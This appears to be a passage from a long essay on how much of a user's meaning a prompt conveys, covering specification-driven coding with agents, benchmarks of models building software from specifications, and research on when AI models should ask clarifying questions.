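The "ladder of specification" ranks requests by how much of the speaker's meaning they state. Overspecification is at the bottom, as in "a cat, not a dog", where the last three words add only emphasis. Full specification is the next rung up, and it states every detail that matters in its domain. Programming languages normally work at this level. The command `x = 1 + 2` fully specifies the value of x, but not where in memory the computer stores it.

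Higher on the ladder, the speaker relies on the listener to infer what is missing, which Wagner and colleagues call pragmatic underspecification. For example, a manager who delegates by telling an engineer to "handle the deployment" trusts the engineer's judgment but would still object to some ways of doing it. Indifference is at the top, as in "use any reasonable color scheme". People move down the ladder when a listener misunderstands them, as when users of image generators lengthen their prompts.

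### The crossover

Let Y be the result the user envisions, and H(Y) its entropy. Wagner and colleagues assume that a formal language always specifies the whole result, so its average length is

L(formal) = H(Y) + R

R stands for redundancy, the text a language requires beyond the minimum, such as brackets and repeated names. "Formal language" here covers the format of the result itself, such as code for a program or notation for a tune. By the same reasoning, it also covers the finished text of a toast.

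An ordinary description can be shorter because it only has to convey the task's specificity, σ bits. But it also has an overhead, which Wagner and colleagues call the translation gap, Δ. An efficient language has short expressions for common things and longer ones for rare things. Ordinary language suits what people talk about in general, which differs from what is common in any one domain. For example, bananas in pictures are usually yellow, but people seldom write "yellow banana" because readers already assume the colour.

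Δ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what is common in the domain and what is common in ordinary language. Suppose 90% of the bananas in a picture collection are yellow and the rest green, but the language treats both colours as equally likely. Naming the colour then takes 1 bit per banana, while a code made for the collection would average 0.47, so the gap is 0.53 bits. If the same language must also serve a collection in which only 10% are yellow, treating the colours as equally likely is the best compromise, and the gap is 0.53 bits for both collections. Wagner and colleagues prove more generally that the average gap for a single language covering several domains grows as the domains differ more from one another.

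A description in words therefore needs at least σ + Δ bits. It can be shorter than the formal version only if

σ + Δ < H(Y) + R

Moving Δ to the other side gives the crossover:

σ* = H(Y) + R − Δ

Suppose H(Y) = 1,000 bits, R = 200 and Δ = 500. The formal version is then 1,200 bits long whatever the user cares about, and σ* is 700. If the task's specificity is 300, a description in words takes at least 800 bits, so it could be up to a third shorter than the formal version. At a specificity of 800, it takes at least 1,300 bits, so the formal version is always shorter. Because σ + Δ is only a minimum, a rambling description of the less specific task could still exceed 1,200 bits.

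### How far the theorem holds

The formula overestimates the description needed for very loose tasks. When σ is zero, the user will accept anything and needs to say nothing, yet the formula still gives 500 bits. This happens because it adds all of Δ, the overhead of describing the entire result, even when the message conveys only part of it. If the overhead grew in proportion to σ, each bit conveyed would take 1.5 bits of words. The task with a specificity of 300 would then need 450 bits instead of 800, and the crossover would move from 700 to 800. At full specification, both versions give 1,500 bits of words against 1,200 of code, so the correction doesn't change the claim about exact work.

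If the formal language is wordy enough, no task can reach the crossover. If R were 600, for example, σ* would be 1,100, which is more than H(Y), the maximum specificity a task can have. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that they need R to be smaller than Δ. They expect it to be, because people design formal languages for particular domains, but they also cite research suggesting that some formal languages are more redundant than English. They don't give measured values of R or Δ for real programs.

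The assumption that a formal text fixes the whole result is also doubtful, because by the paper's own definition an expression in a formal language may stand for a set of things. The newsletter essay *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* uses the same idea to argue that a specification corresponds to a set of acceptable programs, and that code is one member of the set. For example, a request for a tool that converts miles to kilometres allows thousands of programs, and adding "a textbox on a website" rules out many of them. If the customer would be happy with any program that remains, the specification was detailed enough.

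Tests are formal specifications of this open kind. A test that checks whether a program returns the same guest list in alphabetical order will accept any method of sorting. A formal text that states only what matters would need about σ bits plus some redundancy r. When we compare σ + r with σ + Δ, the σ cancels, so there is no crossover, and the language with the smaller overhead is shorter for both loose and exact tasks.

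Length is also a poor measure of effort. Wagner and colleagues grant that formal languages take learning and mental effort, which may raise the threshold, but they say this should not eliminate the crossover. In the example it easily could, because words take at least 1,500 bits at full specification and code takes 1,200. If a bit of code is more than 1.25 times as hard to write as a bit of English, words could be the easier choice at every level. For someone who can't program at all, the comparison of lengths is irrelevant. But counting bits also leaves out the advantage Dijkstra valued most in formal texts, that they make mistakes easier to catch.

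The theorem gives us reason to expect that describing a task saves less work as the task becomes more exact. It doesn't show at what point describing a real project would take more work than doing it, or whether there is such a point.

### A specification that read like code

In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*, a post on the blog Haskell for all dated 17 March 2026, Gabriella Gonzalez argues from experience that describing a program fully can take more work than writing it. Some advocates of coding agents say that developers can now write a specification and leave the code to the agents. Gonzalez examined an example that OpenAI had promoted, a program called Symphony that takes tasks from a project tracker and assigns them to coding agents. OpenAI published a specification for Symphony and invited readers to have an agent build it in any programming language.

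Much of that document was code or something close to it. It listed database fields with their types, set out whole algorithms step by step, and gave the delay before a retry, in milliseconds, as 10,000 × 2^(attempt − 1) up to a maximum. One section repeated earlier settings to help an agent build that part quickly. The retry rule best supports Gonzalez's argument, because the delay has to double each time whether the rule appears in a specification or in a program, and an English paraphrase would be longer than the formula.

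Gonzalez then asked the agent Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell. The first version had several bugs. After the agent fixed them, the program kept running but made no progress on a trivial test task, creating an empty code repository. The specification was already a sixth as long as the version of the program OpenAI supplies. Gonzalez thinks expanding it further would end as in Borges's story, where mapmakers produced a map as large as their empire.

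A sixth is still a considerable saving, and one failed build can't show whether the specification was incomplete or the agent implemented it badly. Gonzalez also points to YAML, a format often used for settings files. YAML has an extremely detailed specification and a set of tests, yet most programs that read it don't follow the specification fully. The problem there seems to be implementation, which more detail might not fix.

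classy.dk's *Coding is over. But the specs still need to be written* has a clearer case of a description outgrowing the work. A developer, Drew Breunig, had published a software library that contained no code, only 500 lines of specification and 500 lines of tests. Claude turned them into 250 lines of Python. A careful programmer would have wanted tests in any case, but the prose alone was twice as long as the program. Between them, the two projects have specifications from a sixth of the program's length to twice its length, so there is no standard exchange rate between descriptions and code.

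### Revision and shared conventions

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, had answered Dijkstra a few months before Gonzalez's post. In *On the success of 'natural language programming'* (2025), he points out that almost every program already begins in ordinary language, because customers say what they want and programmers ask what they mean. If a customer wants a daily average, someone has to ask whether that is the mean or the median. Brooker argues that critics imagine a messy description turning into a perfect program in one step, so they count every further round of clarification as a failure. He thinks people arrive at a specification through those rounds.

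The crossover theorem assumes a single message. Wagner and colleagues note that repeated attempts make the ordinary-language route longer, which is true of the total word count. But the theorem also assumes that the user knows from the start what result they want. A user who doesn't will need several attempts in code as well.

Brooker also argues that an agreed specification becomes context for later requests. Once a team has settled what "authenticated" means, it can use the word without explaining it again. Shared conventions like this let a short text stand for a lot of code. An agent can meet the request "Read the settings from a YAML file", for example, by using an existing library. But a programmer can call the same library in a line or two, so conventions shorten code as well as prose. Prose has the advantage only when the reader knows conventions that aren't built into the programming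 language, such as what customers expect of a checkout page.

In *What Kind of Programming is Natural Language Programming?* (2025), Don Syme, a researcher at GitHub, compares instructing a computer in ordinary language to constraint programming, in which the programmer states conditions and the software finds a solution that meets them. He argues that what critics call ambiguity is often useful generality, and that the skill frequently lies in specifying less.

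Brooker accepts that some work needs exact notation. His example is Paxos, a method that lets several computers agree on a value even if some of them fail. Many programmers have built it from a well-known prose explanation, and an ambiguity in that explanation causes a common bug. For work like this he would go back to a programming language or mathematics, and he doesn't regard that as a defeat.

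### Specification-driven development in practice

Developers now call this way of working specification-driven development. Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, defines it as treating the specification as the source of truth, and code as something generated from it or checked against it. Brooker, in *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall*, says developers keep revising the specification and the code follows, whereas in the older "waterfall" method a team fixes every requirement before anyone starts to program. Amazon sells a tool for this called Kiro, and Brooker has written for its blog.

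For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners, read Reddit discussions and analysed specifications from 266 popular public projects. Using an AI model to judge a sample of 1,000 documents, they estimate that 77.6% of the specifications contain implementation detail, meaning how to build the software as well as what it should do. Three quarters of the documents with such detail named particular classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions. The guidance in the two most widely used tools is to leave all this out, but developers said they added it where they didn't trust the agent to manage alone, or where it couldn't know something, such as how the company's internal systems connect.

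So Gonzalez is right that specifications tend to become more like code. The evidence on whether people revise them is mixed. Of the specification files, 81.5% had only one recorded version, but that figure overstates the neglect. The most common tool writes a new file for every change and then archives it, so most of its files were never meant to be revised. Still, interviewees described documents that had gone out of date. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a specification says that a login session expires after 30 minutes, a later change makes it 60, and nobody updates the document. Anyone who later compares the specification with the code can see that they disagree, but not which is right.

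Most practitioners found that specifications made agents more reliable, though they couldn't tell how much of this came from improvements in the models themselves. The drawbacks were easier to see. One team reported on Reddit that working from specifications took two to three times as many tokens and about twice as long as prompting directly, and that the team couldn't prove the code was any better. Most people wrote specifications for large features and fixed small bugs with an ordinary prompt.

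That habit fits an argument in an article from O'Reilly, a technical publisher, that a moderately detailed specification minimises the total work of writing it, reviewing the result and correcting it. With too little detail, someone has to check and correct draft after draft. Too much detail is slow to write and leaves outdated prose that agents may try to follow along with the current code. Routine work that is easy to test justifies more detail than exploratory work. The article reports no measurements, so its argument is a reasoned guess.

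### How well 2026 models build from specifications

Models have become much better at building software from a detailed specification. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one that studied missing requirements) gave agents an empty workspace, a document describing what the software should do, and a contract specifying the exact names and forms of its commands. The agent had to deliver a complete project, which counted as solved only if it passed every hidden test.

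GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of the 17 tasks, averaging about 15 minutes and $5 per task, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14. With different agent software, the same models solved only 12 and 11, respectively. The two projects Astra failed in its best run passed 505 of 507 tests and 308 of 320. Weaker models lowered the overall success rate to 134 of 306 runs, but of the 121 finished projects that failed, 95 passed at least 90% of their tests. The results don't show whether the last few tests failed because the specification was unclear or because the agent overlooked something in it.

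Language models wrote these specifications from finished open-source projects, and the team repaired them until a version of the original program passed all the tests and reviewers found no more gaps. Most specifications lack this advantage, since someone describing software that doesn't exist yet has no finished program to check the description against. The first 11 tasks also came from well-known projects that were very likely in the training data of the agents' models, so the agents may have recalled details that the document lacked.

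MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and the evaluation organisation METR, supplies an even fuller specification. The agent gets documentation, example tests and a copy of the original program that it can run but not read, so it can test how the program behaves when the documentation is unclear. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, work that Epoch AI estimates would take an unaided engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported in July that models could not yet solve the hardest tasks, but that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored only about 30%. On Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), which tests building web applications from scratch, Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December with 83.5%.

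A failed build like Gonzalez's is therefore probably less likely now than in March. Neither Zero2Repo nor MirrorCode affects her argument about where the exact detail has to come from, because the agents in both received that detail in full.

### Words for the aims, notation for the exact parts

Few tasks need the same precision throughout, and people can describe different parts in different ways. Suppose the earlier example is split into two halves, each with H(Y) = 500, R = 100 and Δ = 250. The user has loose requirements for one half, with a specificity of 50, and exact requirements for the other, with a specificity of 500. By the theorem, words alone take at least 300 + 750 = 1,050 bits, and formal language alone takes 600 + 600 = 1,200. Using words for the loose half and formal language for the exact half can reduce the total to 300 + 600 = 900. The mixture still takes the fewest bits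 if the translation gap grows in proportion to what the words convey.

Wagner and colleagues recommend systems that allow such mixtures, and people already use several. Someone can ask an image generator for a "professional business portrait" and add a sketch to show the layout. A programmer who asks an agent to change existing code supplies a formal text, the code itself, along with the request. The tasks in Zero2Repo are mixed as well. In one, a prose requirement is that users can choose how the program reads decimal numbers, and the contract gives the exact form of the command. Tests are especially useful for the exact parts because they check the same condition every time, however often they run, as O'Reilly notes.

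The brother can do the same without any programming. He can ask for something warm, mostly funny and two minutes long, and paste in the Portuguese blessing. Describing the blessing precisely enough to get the right one would take longer than copying it. If he wants the band to play the tune his father used to whistle, a line of musical notation will specify it better than a paragraph about notes going up and down. If he can't write music, he can hum the tune into his phone.

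## Questions, examples and corrections after the first prompt

The brother doesn't have to think of everything before he types, because the model can ask him questions. His answer can add information that no amount of computation could extract from his original seven words. But he will put up with only a few questions, so the model needs a way to choose which ones to ask.

### Choosing a question

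Suppose three choices about the toast are still open: whether it is funny or tender, whether it mentions the father, and whether it includes teasing. That makes eight possible readings of the request. If all eight are equally likely, it takes 3 bits of information to identify the right one. Either answer the brother gives to "Should I mention your father?" leaves four readings, which take 2 bits to tell apart, so his answer provides 1 bit.

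The model could instead ask, "Do you want a funny toast that teases your sister and leaves your father out?" This describes only one of the eight readings. One time in eight the brother says yes, and the model needs to ask nothing more. Otherwise he says no, and identifying the right reading among the remaining seven takes 2.81 bits. On average, 2.46 bits of uncertainty remain, so this question provides only 0.54 bits of information. Three questions that each split the remaining readings in half always find the right one, while asking about the readings one by one takes 4.4 questions on average.

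Statisticians call this quantity expected information gain. It is the mutual information between the brother's answer and what he wants. If each reading implies one definite answer, it equals the entropy of the answers, so the model only has to work out how evenly they would divide. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, turn this into a procedure:

1. Generate a sample of results that fit the request so far.
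2. Draft several candidate questions.
3. For each result in the sample, work out how a user who wanted that result would answer each question.
4. Calculate each question's information gain from the split, and subtract the cost of asking it.
5. Ask the question with the highest score, add the answer to the request, and start again.

Kobalczyk and colleagues tried this procedure on an animal version of 20 Questions and on programming tasks in which each question was a test case, such as what a program should return for a given input. The chosen questions generally narrowed down the possibilities better than questions a model wrote when told only to ask a good one. The advantage was smaller for GPT-4o mini than for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the procedure may add little to current models. In the animal game, treating the sampled animals as equally likely also worked better than weighting them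 by the model's own probabilities. The researchers conclude that those probabilities were biased towards the wrong animals.

The procedure can only find questions that separate the results in its sample. In the earlier example, training has pushed a model into leaving the father out 98% of the time. If the model generates 20 toasts, there is a 67% chance that none of them mentions him (0.98²⁰). In that case, every toast gives the same answer to the question about the father, so the question scores zero and the model never asks it. Kobalczyk and colleagues told the model to produce a diverse sample, which helps, but a possibility the model never generates still won't lead to a question.

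### When a question is worth the interruption

Information gain measures how much a question would settle, but not whether it matters. If the brother doesn't care whether the toast opens with "Good evening" or "Friends", asking him gains a full bit if both are equally likely, and it wastes his time. To decide whether to ask, a system also needs to estimate what a wrong guess would cost. The expected saving is the chance that the guess is wrong multiplied by the cost of putting it right. Here are some invented figures for the toast:

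| Open choice | Chance of a wrong guess | Time to fix it | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to mention the father | 50% | 4 minutes | 120 seconds |
| Length | 10% | 2 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Language | 1% | 5 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Opening words | 50% | None | 0 seconds |

If it takes the brother 15 seconds to read and answer a question, only the one about his father is worth asking. Once he is answering that, a question about length might take him just five more seconds, which would make it worth asking too.

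Kobalczyk and colleagues include a cost in their formula, but for simplicity they give every question the same cost. This doesn't change which question comes first or how far the answers narrow the possibilities. They leave open how a system should detect that a request is ambiguous and when it should stop asking questions.

### Facts that change the plan

In planning problems, researchers can calculate exactly how much a missing fact worsens a plan. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 tasks such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The AI agent gets a request and incomplete records. An operator, played by a person or another model, knows facts that are missing from both, and the agent can question the operator before it submits a plan.

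A plan's loss is 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if nobody could carry it out. In between, it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one. To value a missing fact, Tang and colleagues compare the problem in which the fact holds with the problem in which it doesn't:

Δ = min over plans x of max{loss of x without the fact, loss of x with the fact}

Δ is the loss the agent risks by not asking, even if it picks the safest plan. When one plan is best in both cases, Δ is zero and asking can't improve the decision.

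In a candy-blending task, for example, a change in the price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but leaves the best blend the same, so the agent doesn't need to be told about it. A change in the price of maltose does alter the best blend. The value of a fact can also depend on what other information the agent has. In a task about door-to-door rides, a 25-minute limit on each ride makes no difference if the records are otherwise correct, but it does once the agent has information about the day's other changes.

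Tang and colleagues paired many of the important facts with similar but unimportant ones. In the ride task, one vehicle has to be back by 10:00 and the other by 10:40, but only the first deadline changes the best plan. An agent that understands its own plan should ask about the first vehicle more often than the second.

When the four models in the main experiment received every fact at the start, their first plans were impossible to carry out on 5% to 28% of tasks. When they had to ask for the facts, this rose to 58% to 98%. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the similar-looking facts that didn't. Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions and learned only 37% of the important facts.

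The benchmark is harder than ordinary life because the operator answers only questions about a specific object. An agent that asks "Any other constraints?" learns nothing, whereas a real dispatcher might reply that one van has to be back early. The operator in the main experiment was also a model. With people in that role, one of the four agents, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced an impossible first plan in 33% of sessions on 22 tasks, still far more than the 6% when it had all the facts. The four agents don't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may ask better questions.

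### Knowing how much is missing

A model that notices a request is incomplete can still misjudge how much is missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems where the exact number of missing facts needed for an answer was known. In the logic problems, models mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one only 0.6% of the time. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it.

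The models also had trouble identifying which facts were missing. No model picked exactly the right set more than 40% of the time when two facts were missing, or more than 20% when three were. Telling them how many facts were missing helped only a little. In live exchanges, they often answered before getting all the facts they needed. They solved the same logic problems when given all the missing facts, so reasoning wasn't the obstacle.

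A poor first question did little harm if the second was useful. For 12 of 14 models, these exchanges came within five percentage points of exchanges that started well in how often they ended with enough information. The order of questions mattered more in medical problems, where one answer determines what to ask next. For instance, the examination a doctor should do depends on whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic. Models that asked the right questions in the wrong order reached fewer correct conclusions.

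This study tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on problems that each have one definite answer. When the task is writing a toast, there is no point at which the information becomes sufficient, so it is probably harder to know when to stop gathering it, though stopping early also does less harm.

### Asking about software

Coding agents can also look for the answer themselves. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten the full descriptions of 500 real software problems, removing details such as error messages. Agents then tried to fix each problem using the full description, the short one alone, or the short one with a simulated user who had read the full version.

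Asking questions raised the models' success by up to 74% compared with the short description alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success it had with the full description. However, Vijayvargiya and colleagues had to make asking compulsory to get these results. When the models could choose, they almost never asked without encouragement, and encouragement worked better on some models than others. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly judged whether to ask 89% of the time when it was told that questions were critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, and Llama 3.1 70B asked about complete and incomplete descriptions alike.

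The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions, mostly about how the program should behave. Qwen asked six but learned only about as much as Claude Sonnet 4, because some were about things it could have found in the code. DeepSeek-V2 often asked for technical details that a user wouldn't know. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes the same difficulty, noting that hardly any user could describe the internal state of a cache manager. Anyone can respond to "Can you provide more details?", but the question gives them little guidance.

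Newer models still miss requirements that nobody wrote down. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 163 real software changes. In one, a user complains that a program strips spaces when it imports tab-separated files. The user doesn't mention that the fix must leave comma-separated files alone, though a developer would expect that. Failure to identify such requirements was the main problem in 24.5% to 46.0% of runs. The agents worked alone, so the study doesn't show how well these models would ask about unstated requirements.

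### Why models guess, and how to train them to ask

Models seldom ask questions partly because of how developers train them. Suppose a rater compares two replies to the brother's prompt, a finished toast and a question about his father. The toast gets 6 out of 10 and the question gets 3, because it doesn't provide a toast. If the conversation had continued, the brother's answer might have led to a toast worth 9, or 8 after subtracting a point for the bother of answering. A rater who scores single replies never sees that toast, so training favours the guess. The rater also doesn't know that the father is dead, so a toast that thanks both parents for the party may look good.

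Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, change what training rewards. For each possible reply, another model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward is the average value of the conversations that follow:

reward = average of (success at the task − penalty for length + score for interactivity)

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with a reward that can be higher for asking a question than for guessing, if the question improves the final result enough to justify the user's extra reading and typing. Just instructing the model to ask for clarification, without this training, helped less, and the model sometimes asked unnecessary questions.

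In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, the training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. Questions can therefore save time overall, at least compared with a small model that doesn't ask any. One weakness of the method is that another model scores interactivity, so the training might reward questions just for looking engaging. Another is that it uses simulated users, who may be more helpful than real ones.

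### Answers that arrive one at a time

A model can do worse when a user supplies complete information in pieces instead of all at once. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) cut complete instructions into fragments and had a simulated user reveal no more than one per turn. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model that answers at this point will say three hours. Then the user mentions that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which makes the correct answer five hours.

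Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores fell by an average of 39% when the models received an instruction in fragments over several turns instead of all at once. When they received the same fragments together as a list, they kept 95% of their original score, so very little of the loss came from the rewording. Models tended to propose a full answer too early, guessing what they hadn't been told, and then built on that answer even after new facts had contradicted it. Their best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the difference between good and bad attempts at the same problem more than doubled.

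This loss is separate from the gap between what users write and what they mean, because by the end of the conversation the user has written everything the model needs. Restating everything in a final message recovered part of the loss, raising GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59% to 77%, compared with 93% when it got complete instructions. After a long exchange about the toast, the brother might do better to start a new conversation with all his requirements in one prompt.

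The problem may be temporary. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training a model on its own answers to complete instructions can remove most of the difference. The models trained in that study included small Llama models, and the strongest models Laban and colleagues tested date from early 2025, so neither study shows how much of the problem remains in the leading models of late 2026.

### What a correction conveys

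A user who rejects a result may give the model very little new information. Suppose the model had a 90% chance of guessing each of the brother's twelve choices correctly, and he replies, "This isn't right." At least one guess must be wrong, but the chance that any particular guess is wrong has risen only from 10% to 14% (10% divided by the 72% chance that at least one was wrong). The model still has no good reason to change one choice rather than another. He could instead reply, "Dad should be in it," which is about as short and identifies what to change.

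People often leave out the fact that would correct an AI's mistake. Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies rejected it or hinted at the problem without giving the correcting fact, even though the participants had the facts written in front of them. A simulated user with ordinary instructions did this only 7% of the time. Experiments and training that rely on such simulated users therefore tend to make recovering from a mistake look easier than it is. Tang and colleagues built a second simulated user to withhold the fact as often as people do, and used it in their main experiment.

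Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how much the content of a correction matters to coding agents. When the agents learned only that their work had failed a check, and got one chance to repair it, they fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes. When they also learned which test had failed, they fixed between a quarter and a half. The specifications were detailed, so the agents could in principle have found their programming errors themselves. A model has less to go on when a brother says only "try again" about a toast, because it can't tell from rereading the toast that he wanted his father mentioned.

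### Showing instead of describing

The brother may know what he wants without being able to describe it. He has the text of a toast he loved, given by an uncle. Pasting it into the prompt conveys its length, its rhythm, how soon the first joke comes and how the tone changes near the end. "Funny but warm" would not have conveyed these, and he might never have thought to mention half of them. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 interactive AI systems and finds several that accept examples for this reason. One of them, Gensors, watches for events that a user specifies. A parent who knows what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" but can't list the criteria can supply pictures instead.

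A single example doesn't show which of its features matter. The uncle's toast may open with the weather only because it was raining. More examples help, because features that vary between them probably don't matter. Examples are most informative when they share something unusual. Suppose the brother supplies three toasts he likes, all under two minutes. If half of all toasts are that short, someone who didn't care about length would pick three short ones only one time in eight, while someone who insisted on a short toast would always pick them. By Bayes' rule, the examples multiply the odds that he wants a short one by eight. If nine toasts in ten were that short, the examples would multiply the odds by only about 1.4.

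A demonstration shows both how to do something and what the result looks like. Some of the systems in the review by Ram and colleagues record a user's movements, clicks and keystrokes and treat them as the specification. The brother could record himself telling the story of how his sister crashed his bicycle. Unlike a summary, the recording would keep his own phrases and the order in which he reveals things. It would also contain his hesitations and a detour about the neighbour's dog, and the model would have to infer whether he meant to include them.

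Choosing between drafts is even easier for him, since he only has to recognise what he likes, but it conveys information slowly. A choice between two toasts gives at most 1 bit and requires him to read about 520 words, when the two words "mention Dad" would settle the same question. Choosing among eight drafts could give up to 3 bits, but he would have to read 2,080 words. If the drafts differ in several ways, his choice doesn't show which difference decided it. It would if he compared two drafts that were identical except for a sentence about his father.

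The drafts must also include something close to what he wants. Ram and colleagues point out that a user picking from a fixed set can't supply an answer that is missing from it. They think designers rely too much on showing people options, even when people already know what they want and could say so. But drafts can raise a matter the user hadn't thought about. A brother who has forgotten that toasts often mention parents won't type "mention Dad", but he may notice a sentence about Dad in a draft.

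### Wishes that form along the way

Everything so far assumes that the brother wants something definite, whether or not he can put it into words. Sometimes he doesn't yet. Ram and colleagues distinguish three conditions that can look the same in a prompt:

- **Underconstrained:** any reasonable choice will satisfy the user. This is close to indifference, as with the toast's opening words.
- **Underexpressed:** the user has a specific answer in mind but hasn't conveyed it. The brother has decided that the toast should mention his father and didn't write it down.
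- **Indeterminate:** the user has no answer yet but isn't indifferent. The brother doesn't know how he wants the toast to end, although he would accept some endings and reject others, and he will work out what he wants by looking at them.

Systems in the review tended to fill in an editable default when any reasonable choice would do, propose an interpretation for the user to confirm or correct when the user had an answer but hadn't stated it, and generate a range of possibilities when the user had no answer yet. Using the wrong approach can cause problems. If the model asks the brother how the toast should end before he has any idea, he may say "with something about love" just to have an answer, and the model will then treat that as a requirement. If he has already decided on the ending, offering him five alternatives is a nuisance.

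The review classifies what designers assumed about users, so it can't show how often real users are in each condition. Other research suggests that unsettled wishes are common in at least one kind of work, evaluating the outputs of language models. In a 2024 study of people doing this work, Shreya Shankar and colleagues described what they called criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them define their criteria. Someone may start with a list of what makes a good answer and revise it after seeing a kind of answer they hadn't imagined.

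The data processing inequality limits how much a toast can reveal about X, what the brother wants when he writes the prompt. If he has no wish about the ending yet, X contains nothing about it for him to convey or the model to infer. A longer prompt wouldn't have helped, and the model made no mistake in missing an ending he hadn't chosen. The first draft can still disappoint him, and his reaction helps him decide how the toast should end.

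This differs from the latent preferences that Wagner and colleagues describe, which exist before the user becomes aware of them. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because in both cases the user sees a draft and says, "No, not like that." One way to separate them is to imagine the brother seeing different drafts first. If he would still have settled on the same ending, the preference probably already existed; otherwise, the drafts helped to create it.

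In the second case, the model influences what the user ends up wanting. Ram and colleagues call this co-authored intent, and note that few systems record who contributed what. They cite research on "induced" intents, in which people come to believe that a system's suggestion was their own idea. They also found that almost no system distinguishes a tentative preference from a firm decision. If the brother types "maybe a line in Portuguese?", he is trying out an idea, but most systems would treat it as an instruction.

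Accepting a suggestion isn't a problem in itself, since people also get ideas from friends and books. The brother may be delighted with an ending he would never have thought of. But what he comes to want depends partly on the range of drafts he sees. If they are all funny, he may happily choose the best one and never find out he would have preferred a tender one.

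## Whether any wording could carry the whole of a meaning

Suppose the brother knows exactly what he wants and will write for as long as it takes. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether he could write a prompt that left nothing for the reader to supply. Nobody would write such a prompt, but the answer matters because if no wording is ever complete, the reader always has to supply something. The question is then whether what the prompt leaves out leads to wrong guesses.

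### Whatever can be meant can be said

The American philosopher John Searle thought that words could express the whole of a meaning. His 1969 book *Speech Acts* sets out the principle of expressibility, "whatever can be meant can be said". Someone who answers "Yes" to "Are you going to the movies?" means "Yes, I am going to the movies", and could say so if there were any risk of misunderstanding. On this view, people use short answers, hints and irony by choice, because a sentence that states exactly what they mean is always possible.

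As Navarro-Reyes (2009) explains in *Can We Say What We Mean?*, Searle's principle concerns what is possible in theory. The right words need not already exist, because speakers can learn new words and languages can be extended. For example, English speakers can borrow the Portuguese word *saudade* to talk about a kind of longing.

The principle that any meaning can be expressed is hard to refute, because anyone who claims to have found an exception has to say which meaning it is, and that seems to require expressing it. But people can identify something without describing it, which weakens this defence. The phrase "the way Dad laughed" identifies a particular laugh, but a stranger learns almost nothing from it about how the laugh sounded.

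The philosopher Jerrold Katz held a similar view, and explained that people don't talk so explicitly because conversation would be very slow. *The Limits of Expressibility* (Recanati, 2002) quotes his example, in which "Thank God, he's gone" can stand for a sentence saying that the man who just asked a stupid question about the mental and the physical has left the room. If Katz is right, the brother left his prompt incomplete only to save himself some typing.

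Recanati points out that Arthur Prior had used a nearly identical example in 1959 to argue the opposite. Suppose the brother sits down after his toast and says, "Thank goodness that's over." He is relieved that the toast is behind him, not that it ended at ten past four on 6 June. He could have known that time from the schedule a week earlier, when he felt no relief. Replacing "that's over" with a date makes the sentence more precise but loses what he is glad about.

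### Thoughts that no sentence encodes

The linguist Robyn Carston argues in *Thoughts and Utterances* (2002) that sentences can never fully express the thoughts people use them to convey. *Robyn Carston on semantics, pragmatics and 'encoding'* (Burton-Roberts, 2005) summarises her main argument, which builds on work by Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson. People think from their own point of view, in terms such as "here", "now" and "me", while a sentence in a public language has to work for others who don't share that point of view. A speaker can therefore lead a hearer to a similar thought, but can't put the exact thought into words. Carston accepts that communication usually works, but denies that it works by encoding a whole thought in a sentence for the hearer to decode.

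One of her examples is a set of four utterances:

- "On the table."
- "She put it there."
- "Mary put the book on the table."
- A fuller version of that sentence, which adds Mary's surname (Jones), the book's author (Chomsky) and the table's location (the downstairs sitting room).

In the right setting, any of these wordings could communicate the same thought. Even the longest doesn't specify which Mary Jones, which of Chomsky's books or whose sitting room the speaker means. A speaker could add these details, but the additions would contain more names and descriptions for the hearer to connect with the right things.

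On this view, words are evidence of what a speaker means. In *Linguistic Meaning, Communicated Meaning and Cognitive Pragmatics*, Carston imagines coming into the kitchen at breakfast and seeing her companion search the lower part of a cupboard. She guesses that he wants the marmalade and says, "On the top shelf." She doesn't mention marmalade because he is already thinking about it. Carston argues that speakers generally try to save their hearers effort, which often means being less explicit than they could be.

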